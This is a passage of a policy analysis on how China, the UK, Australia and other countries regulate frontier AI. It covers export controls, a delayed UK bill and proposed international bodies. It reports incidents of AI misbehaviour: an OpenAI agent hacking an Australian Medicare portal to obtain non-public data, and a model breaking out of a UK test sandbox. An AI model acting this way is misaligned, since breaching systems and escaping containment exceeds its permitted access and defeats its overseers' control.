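The most likely reason for the delay is that the government can do most of what it wants without a new law. Ministries already register chatbots, require labels and control exports. The legislature has also amended the Cybersecurity Law instead of writing a new statute. Since January 2026 that law has contained an article that supports AI research and calls for stronger safety supervision. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, September 2026) translates a professor's article,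 published in a party newspaper and the party journal *Qiushi*, on protecting AI development through cybersecurity law.

A comprehensive law would also be harder to revise, since changing rules is easier for a ministry than for a legislature. TC260 has rewritten its framework every year since 2024, and the 2026 version added separate sections on agents and robots. A statute from 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots. Wang said the NDRC would regularly review the coming rules and change outdated ones.

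A third possible reason is competition between ministries. The CAC supervises public AI services, the Ministry of Commerce controls exports, and the NDRC is now preparing rules for the whole life of a model. Passing a single law would require deciding which of them leads. The evidence for rivalry is circumstantial, though, and May's joint policy on AI agents shows that some of these agencies can cooperate.

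Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, shows why the division of powers matters. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the deal was undone after a review by the Ministry of Commerce and a security review led by the NDRC. Under the October draft, similar deals would need an export licence, which would give the Commerce Ministry itself more control over them, whether or not it wrote the rule for that purpose.

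### Growth, stability and scarce chips

The government has strong economic reasons not to limit development. In August 2025 the State Council began an "AI+" programme to spread AI throughout the economy and society, according to *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report by the government think tank CAICT. Chinese developers also have less computing power than their American rivals. A domestic cap on training would add to the limit US chip controls already impose and make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up.

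Chinese companies have relied on open weights to compensate for this disadvantage. They lose revenue by giving models away, but they gain users and trust abroad. This explains why the export draft is so lenient on open releases. A ban on publishing weights would protect Chinese technology but end the practice that made it popular.

Concern for social stability pushes the other way, toward restriction, but mostly of how the public uses AI. A chatbot that spreads political criticism threatens the party only once the public can talk to it. This fits a system that examines public services closely and leaves research alone. Jobs are a newer worry. Wang said the government would monitor how AI affects employment and provide a safety net for workers who lose out, which suggests that officials also see mass unemployment as a danger.

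### Does Beijing take loss of control seriously?

Observers disagree about whether Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI or use the language of safety to pursue other aims. Some of the evidence for real concern predates the incidents of summer 2026. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models in the previous version of the framework, from September 2025. They describe that version as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks, which makes it more than a message to foreign governments.

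Officials responsible for security have also become more specific about the dangers. On 1 September Wang Lihong of the CAC called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. The danger no longer comes only from American models, since Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. A mandatory standard for agents would also impose costs on China's own companies, and a government interested only in appearances would have little reason to do that.

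The sceptics' best evidence is the export list. The ministry said that controls on AI would keep it "under human control", but the same announcement covers solar panels and gene therapies, where loss of control is not an issue. Chinese companies are strong in all of these technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, in the state newspaper Global Times, cites analysts who said the revision would prevent "the outflow of core technologies". HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a Hong Kong commentary that welcomes the controls, describes them as protection for strategic assets and as bargaining chips against Washington.

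China had already used the catalogue this way in 2020, when it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its US business was sold to an American company (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) interprets the other controls of October 2026, including those on tunnelling machines and dredgers, as a search for new leverage now that other countries are reducing their dependence on Chinese rare earths.

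The details of the AI proposal are mixed evidence on whether China is motivated by safety or by protecting its industry. Training efficiency and popularity measure commercial value, and a model that ranks highly on them need not be dangerous. An export ban on malicious code generators also would not prevent an accident inside China. On the other hand, the outright ban covers tools that can escape sandboxes or copy themselves, while commercially valuable frontier models need only a licence. A government that cared only about protecting its industry would probably have put its best models under the stricter rule.

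Chinese leaders may not see much conflict between these aims. Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security", which ChinaTalk quotes to explain why the controls combine the two. The concern about losing control is probably real, at least among the regulators and experts who write the standards, but so far it has produced mostly guidance. The binding rules protect political order at home and Chinese technology abroad. The agent standard and the NDRC's rules will be a better test of how much growth the government would give up for safety, because they could restrict what Chinese companies do inside China.

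## Why is the UK alarmed about advanced AI but slow to legislate?

Unlike China's ministries, which can write binding rules without a vote in the legislature, the British government needs a vote, but it can usually count on winning. Labour won a large majority in the House of Commons in July 2024, the Commons has no filibuster, and the House of Lords can delay most bills by only about a year. By convention, the Lords also do not block bills promised in the governing party's manifesto, and Labour's manifesto promised a bill on frontier AI. By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced that bill, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham was warning that AI might outrun human control. Because few others could have blocked the bill, the delay mostly reflects ministers' own unwillingness.

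### How Labour's promise slipped

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Peter Kyle, technology secretary until September 2025, said he would legislate to make frontier developers release their safety data (PoliticsHome). Developers already let the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test some models before release, and in February 2025 Kyle said a law would make this compulsory. He was confident Donald Trump would not object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Such a law would have put Britain at level 2 of the strictness scale before any American state.

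Kyle had reason to think about Trump's reaction. That same month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, and the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. Transformer saw the new name mainly as an attempt to please Trump, but also as a sharper focus on catastrophic risks. Ministers' wish to stay close to Washington clearly affected how they talked about AI and probably made them more cautious about the bill, although Kyle said publicly that the bill did not conflict with close ties to Washington.

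The government planned to consult the public before legislating. A witness told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the consultation had reportedly been delayed until the new year, and that the government wanted the bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's" (UK Parliament). The witness expected this scope to leave out systems such as ChatGPT. Kyle then moved to another post, leaving the promised bill to his successor, Liz Kendall.

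Ministers increasingly answered questions about safety by talking about growth. In a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of new "AI growth zones" in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east of England (Hansard, 2025). American technology companies are among the likeliest investors in such projects, and a frontier AI law would apply to some of them. In February 2026 Lord Leong, a government spokesman in the Lords, acknowledged that some experts expect AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, but the government's position in that debate was that it would legislate "where necessary", without stifling innovation or making Britain less competitive (Hansard, 2026).

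Labour supporters of a frontier AI bill blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. Parliamentary time is limited, but the government found room for bills on related subjects and could have given one of those slots to a frontier AI bill. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Ministers are also taking a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through Parliament.

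### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat in the Cabinet. At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan gave a new reason for not legislating. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

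John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can train on material that it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the training is unlikely to be a crime. The law also has little effect on training abroad. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

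A shortage of data centres is not a legal barrier either, and the government's growth zones are meant to reduce it. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would apply only to building models in Britain. Labour's promise could also cover models that companies train in California and sell to British customers, and a duty to submit those models for testing would apply wherever the data centres are.

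### Sobel's bill and the lawmakers' letter

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted for him, would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating such a system and would create powers to monitor and control AI development. Its stated aim is to prevent superintelligence "within the United Kingdom". It would be a level 4 law, but it would stop very little current work because most frontier developers train their models elsewhere.

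Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech in favour of a new law. Private members' bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says backbenchers often propose them to draw attention to an issue.

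Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham about the bill and also asked him to seek an international agreement. Stan reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They make up only about one in twenty members of the two houses, so the government could reject the ban without risking its majority.

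A less drastic law has wider support. Sobel says more than 125 parliamentarians back ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Such rules are much closer to what Labour promised. He also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which in September called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee warned that British regulators cannot test models before release or keep dangerous ones off the market (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

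### What "Guardrails for growth" recommends

The most detailed British plan for a frontier AI law comes from the Commons committee that oversees the business department. On 13 October the committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). Five weeks later it published its report, HC 689. Seven of the committee's 11 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, are Labour MPs, so ministers can't dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

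Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules:

1. no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable;
2. no statutory power to gain access to models;
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and internal use before release;
5. no duty to provide evidence of safety before release;
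6. no mandatory reporting of incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that no one can reverse;
9. inadequate rules on liability and compensation;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The Hugging Face breach exposed the fourth gap, and the eighth concerns open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

At the October hearing, OpenAI's representative cited its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that it takes safety seriously. The model "didn't refuse enough", he said, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The example also shows why the committee wants a law, because OpenAI set the standard and judged its own model, and no British authority could have stopped the release if OpenAI had decided to go ahead. The committee found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves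 whether they meet them.

It therefore wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. SCL, an association for technology lawyers, reports that the regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. This division of roles would help AISI keep the trust of developers, who may share more with researchers than with an authority that can punish them.

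The power to pause training would take the law beyond level 3. The regulator would decide case by case when to use it, whereas Sobel's bill would ban some kinds of system in advance. But the committee notes that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, so control over market access would be easier to enforce than a pause, as in the EU.

The committee's report tries to answer the government's worry about growth. The committee argues that people and businesses will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that AI could add up to £38 billion to annual output each year, leaving the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. These figures use the top of an estimate by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. At the bottom of that range, the gain would be about £12 billion a year. The argument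 about trust is plausible, but the figures estimate the value of AI and do not show how much growth a law would add or remove.

### The prime minister's warning of 30 November

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Parliament's committees, that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could begin to cause significant harm (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). His main concern was recursive self-improvement.

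Burnham relied on a letter he had received from AISI that weekend. AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said it remained "highly uncertain".

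AISI has measured part of this acceleration. It had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months (ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). In one year, that is the difference between:

- doubling every eight months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times longer
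- doubling every five months: 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 times longer

Cyber tasks are only one kind of work, so this trend does not show how close AI is to improving itself without people.

A cyberattack had also just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The government's main legislative response is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make operators of essential services, data centres and IT providers improve their defences and report serious attacks within 24 hours (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The bill places these duties on the likely victims of an attack and would not require OpenAI or Anthropic to make their models safer.

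For frontier AI, Burnham proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

He wants the G20 to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, under the British presidency. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked developers to cooperate with AISI. He did not announce a frontier AI bill.

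| Proposal | Form | Level | Power to stop a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's bill | UK law | 4 | Ban on superintelligence |
| HC 689 | UK law | 3, with a power that reaches 4 | Regulator can pause training and block deployment |
| Burnham's guardrails | International agreement | 2 | Unspecified |

The second guardrail resembles a level 1 duty and the third a level 2 duty. The first might imply a level 3 power, but Burnham did not say whether governments or developers would "step in".

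### Is a global agreement a substitute for a British law?

Burnham has good reasons to want an agreement. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, but its parent company is American, and only the United States and China have direct authority over most frontier developers. Britain can also offer expertise that other governments lack, since AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

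An international agreement could also lead to a domestic law. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*), and Parliament could write them into a statute. If other countries had already accepted the standards, ministers would have less reason to fear losing investment or angering Washington. A binding treaty might force the government to legislate, because treaties do not change British law until Parliament passes an act.

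But the Manchester Compact is unlikely to be a binding treaty. The G20 works by consensus, so binding rules would need the support of the United States, and Trump rejects international guardrails. The group usually produces political declarations, which governments can sign without changing their laws. Burnham could seek a smaller group of willing countries, but a group without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers he is worried about. Even a binding agreement can take years to have any effect at home. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2024, but when a minister praised it in early 2026, a peer replied "Fine words" and reminded the Lords of the duties it would create.

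Timing is another problem. Burnham said the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit, and at AISI's faster rate of doubling, AI could do cyber tasks more than five times longer by then. HC 689 supports an international convention but says that pursuing one must not delay safeguards at home. A British precedent gives that position some support. In a debate on superintelligence recorded in Hansard, a peer cited the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos in the laboratory. The British rule later helped set a standard for other countries.

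Whether Britain needs an international agreement before it legislates depends on the kind of law. There is good reason to wait before imposing a level 4 limit on training, because developers could avoid it by moving abroad. There is little reason to wait before requiring incident reports and outside testing, since California, Illinois and the EU have already adopted such rules without a global agreement, and Britain could make compliance a condition of selling models to the British public.

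The compact also cannot explain most of the delay, since the government had already put off its bill for two years when Burnham proposed the compact. The earlier reasons, growth and relations with Washington, still apply. A lack of expertise is not a convincing explanation either, because AISI gives Britain better technical advice than most governments have.

Burnham may be moving towards legislation. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and is now relieved that he did. Before giving evidence, he acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail. The next King's Speech, which sets out the government's bills for the next session, will be a better sign of his intentions. Britain could negotiate the compact and legislate at the same time, but if the speech doesn't include a frontier AI bill, the compact will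 look more like a substitute for legislation.

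## What can countries without a leading AI developer do?

Britain has Google DeepMind in London and a well-funded institute for testing models. Most countries have neither. Few of them have put strict duties on frontier AI, even though they have no frontier developer to protect. Some want an AI industry of their own, some want good foreign products, and some want data centres. Australia is a special case because an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites in June 2026.

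| Country | Law or plan | Demands on frontier developers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks; report the results to a ministry | 1 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Cooperate with government policy | None |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, Senate version of December 2024 | Test for and reduce systemic risks; regulator could suspend a system | 3 |
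| India | Guidelines of November 2025 | Voluntary measures | None |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Duties depend mainly on how people use a system | Outside the scale |
| Saudi Arabia | Draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 | None | None |
| Australia | Plan of November 2026 | Allow independent evaluation; report incidents rapidly | 2 |
| Canada | Strategy of June 2026 | None | None |

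### South Korea and Japan want their own industry

South Korea aims to become one of the world's top three AI powers and subsidises Korean companies that build large models. Most of its AI Basic Act promotes the industry or regulates particular uses, such as AI in medical care. One article requires developers of advanced models, meaning those trained with more than a set amount of compute, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as in California. Korean models probably fall below it, because they have been much smaller than the leading American ones.

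The penalties are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with $1 million in California. The ministry can fine a developer that neglects the safety duty only if the developer disobeys an order to correct the violation. The government also promised a grace period on fines of at least a year, until January 2027 or later. The act does require large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in South Korea, which gives the ministry a local contact for its orders.

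Japan's AI Promotion Act has no penalties. It created a headquarters led by the prime minister to write a national AI plan, and it requires companies to cooperate with government policy. If a use of AI violates people's rights, the government can investigate and give the company advice. Existing laws on privacy and copyright still apply.

Both laws suggest that a government can be lenient toward an industry it only hopes to have. France was similarly lenient in 2023, when Mistral was a few months old.

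### Brazil, India and Vietnam mostly buy AI

Brazil, India and Vietnam have some developers of their own but rely heavily on foreign models. The Brazilian Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Like the EU's AI Act, the Senate's version would ban a few uses, regulate high-risk ones and put extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Regulators could fine a company up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) or 2% of its turnover, and could suspend a system.

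India decided against a general AI law for now. The IT ministry's November 2025 guidelines argue that existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, cover many of the risks. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint".

Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025. It sorts systems by risk and applies most of its requirements to the high-risk ones. This is practical for a country that imports its models, because Vietnamese officials can inspect the hospital or bank that uses a system but not the developer that trained the underlying model.

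These three countries are in a similar position, but one chose a strict bill, another chose no law and the third chose a law on uses of AI. Dependence on foreign models therefore doesn't explain much by itself.

### The Gulf states compete for data centres

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia offer AI companies land, cheap energy and state money. OpenAI and its partners are building Stargate UAE, a data centre complex in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

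To attract such projects, a government may go as far as giving up part of its authority over data centres in its territory. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would do this to win customers, by letting foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under another country's law.

The Gulf states also need American permission to buy the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It attached security and reporting requirements. A Gulf government that imposed strict conditions on American developers would risk losing them as tenants and being refused a licence for more chips.

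### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia also wanted data centres. On 15 July 2026 its government set up an office to write standards for them and to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. At that time, nobody in the government knew that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its portals almost four weeks earlier.

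The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health statistics agency. Then it hacked a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, in Australian time:

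- 19 June: the agent enters the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI has found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office learns of the breach.

A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery, like New York's, would have cut the second delay from at least 29 days to no more than 3. It would not have shortened the first delay, of up to 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. Australia had not noticed it either, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might have stayed undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An effective law would therefore have to make developers monitor their agents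 as well as report what they find.

#### From an inquiry to a planned law

A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties was already studying AI when the breach became public. On 12 October it advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, where they would report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

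The government announced its own plan on 10 November. To operate in Australia, frontier companies would have to keep security controls during development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and follow updated standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came without a draft bill, a start date or thresholds for deciding which models the rules would cover.

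A new regulator would enforce these duties, while Australia's AI Safety Institute would run the evaluations. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One is to consider making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm, which would be hard to show when an agent acted on its own.

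The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Developers that train abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, so the American or British institute might evaluate their systems for Australia. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using a company's mandatory incident report to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently. Companies would have less reason to hide incidents, but a regulator that depends on their reports might struggle to prove wrongdoing without them.

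The government had aimed to introduce a bill by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, but by November the bill was not expected until early 2027, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. Labor has no Senate majority, but the committee's bipartisan letter suggests that the party can find the votes.

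#### Why a minor breach had a large effect

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences of the breach minor. The target and the delay probably mattered more, because Medicare is a trusted institution and OpenAI had informed the government through an inbox that staff checked once a day. Australians were also already worried about AI. In an August survey described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), 44% saw it as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

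The government also lost little industry support over the plan, since Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Albanese still wants investment, too. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that Australia wants to "reap the potential benefits of AI" and that public acceptance is critical for this. OpenAI is still helping to build a huge data centre near Sydney.

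Countries that are harmed don't always pass a law. OpenAI's agents interacted with US government websites as well, but Congress has passed no law in response. Australia's government wanted to legislate once it had a reason, and Australia has no president who could veto its bill.

### Market access and data-centre sites as leverage

Australia's plan relies on the threat of barring developers that refuse to comply from its market. Brazil has shown that this threat can work. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked Elon Musk's social network X for defying court orders. X complied after about five weeks, paying its fines and appointing a legal representative in the country.

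A developer has reason to comply as long as this costs less than losing the market. Suppose that its sales are spread around the world in proportion to economic output, which was about $117 trillion in 2025. The sales at stake would then be roughly:

- in Australia alone: 1.8 ÷ 117 ≈ 1.5%
- in the 20 countries whose leaders signed the Finnish–Norwegian appeal for an international AI body: 18 ÷ 117 ≈ 15%

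Sales in a country that makes up even 1.5% of a developer's market would probably cover the cost of incident reports and an outside evaluation, especially if the developer already does this work for Illinois or the EU. But the developer would not stop training a model it expects to sell everywhere else just to keep those sales.

The United States can retaliate against a country that carries out the threat. Canada planned a digital services tax that would have fallen mainly on American technology companies. Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In July he announced a 50% tariff on Brazil, citing Brazilian court orders against American social media companies among his reasons. The Australian committee also worried that foreign export controls or a supplier's decision could cut off Australia's access to advanced models.

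A country with suitable sites for data centres can set conditions for using them. Australia's committee wants security agencies to have early access to new models that companies train there. It also suggests that large projects set aside some computing power for public use. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data-centre operators to pay for public computing.

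A developer can escape siting conditions by training somewhere else, and each new condition makes this more attractive. The committee's report, for example, would also make companies that train in Australia pay for Australian books, music and journalism. If they respond by staying away, the security agencies will get no early access. A government has more leverage after construction, when a company has spent billions on buildings it cannot move, but changing the terms then may scare off the next investor.

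### Control of the chip supply

Several countries without a leading AI developer make things that every leading developer needs. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of some essential chemicals and equipment. If any one of these countries stopped its exports, production of new AI chips would fall sharply.

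Unlike market access, this could let a few governments limit training itself. It would work slowly, though, because developers could keep using the chips they already have, and TSMC could keep running its existing machines for as long as it had parts and maintenance. A halt would slow the growth of computing power but would not affect existing models.

The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, but they did it to China and at American urging. Using the same power against American developers would be much harder, for several reasons:

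- **American technology.** ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. The United States could withhold them.
- **Lost sales.** About three quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from customers in North America. A government that cut them off would badly damage its own most valuable company.
- **Military protection.** Taiwan depends on American weapons and possible American help against a Chinese attack. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are treaty allies of the United States.
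- **Relocation.** TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and a threat from Taiwan would give the United States a reason to move more production there.

China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple, cheap chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, European carmakers began to run short of parts, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control. A dispute over AI chips would put far more at risk.

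### The Finnish–Norwegian call for an international body

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and to give evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

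The text has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. News reports often incorrectly mention 22 countries. The other countries at the launch were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

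The United States, China, Britain, France, Brazil, India and Vietnam did not sign. Japan and South Korea did not sign either, so the Netherlands was the only signatory that is a major supplier of chip technology. Taiwan is not a UN member and would have trouble joining a UN institution anyway. Other leaders can still sign the appeal.

The appeal has no legal force. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds for intervention, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Stubb also prefers this model but left the form open so that countries sceptical of the UN could take part.

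IAEA inspectors can visit nuclear sites because governments have signed agreements that let them in. An AI inspector would need the same permission from the United States to enter OpenAI's offices and from China to enter DeepSeek's. The IAEA also had the support of both superpowers when it began in 1957. Stubb hopes that the United States and China will join and thinks some safeguards would serve their interests. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers decided not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. This probably made signing easier for the Emirates and other countries that want data centres.

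Some of the work has continued outside the UN. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes a declaration made in Paris on 9 November, in which Finland, other governments and some of the largest AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The companies' participation matters because they can open their models to evaluators without waiting for a treaty, though they can also stop doing so.

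### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a different model in September, based on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 set up the board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to monitor risks to the world's financial system and make recommendations. It cannot enforce them, but its members include bank regulators from the United States, China and other large economies, who can turn its recommendations into national rules.

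Carney's "technology stability board" would do something similar for AI. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would evaluate models before release to check that they do what they are supposed to. Solomon discussed the idea with other G7 ministers on 22 September, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Uuk notes that three advocacy groups have since asked EU leaders to support it.

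The global safety board that Canada wants did not exist by early December. Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 3 December that the country wanted to "set something up very quickly", days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems. But he would not say whether other governments had agreed to the board, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Canada has published no list of the board's members or powers.

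A board of this kind would be easier to create than a nuclear-style inspectorate because it needs no treaty. But it would depend entirely on national regulators to act on its findings, and Canada has no frontier AI law for its regulators to apply. An earlier bill on high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. The June 2026 strategy promised privacy and online safety laws and a public supercomputer, according to Engadget's *Canada Prime Minister Mark Carney announces questionable national AI strategy*. Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says* reports that when reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading on AI safety, he pointed to planned chatbot rules and funding for researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

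Canada also has a developer to consider, the Toronto company Cohere. Aidan Gomez, who runs it, accused the leading American companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them" by setting the safety standards themselves, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). An international board could address his complaint about who writes the rules if smaller developers and their governments had a say. But Cohere would also benefit commercially from looser standards.

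### Could a coalition restrain the United States and China?

Carney has argued that middle powers should act together because each is too weak to bargain with a great power alone. The argument has some force when applied to AI. A developer can ignore Australia more easily than a group that includes Germany, Canada and Spain, and the United States would find it harder to punish twenty countries than one. If the group set one testing standard, a company would not have to prepare separately for each member. The members could also share evaluators, since few of them have enough.

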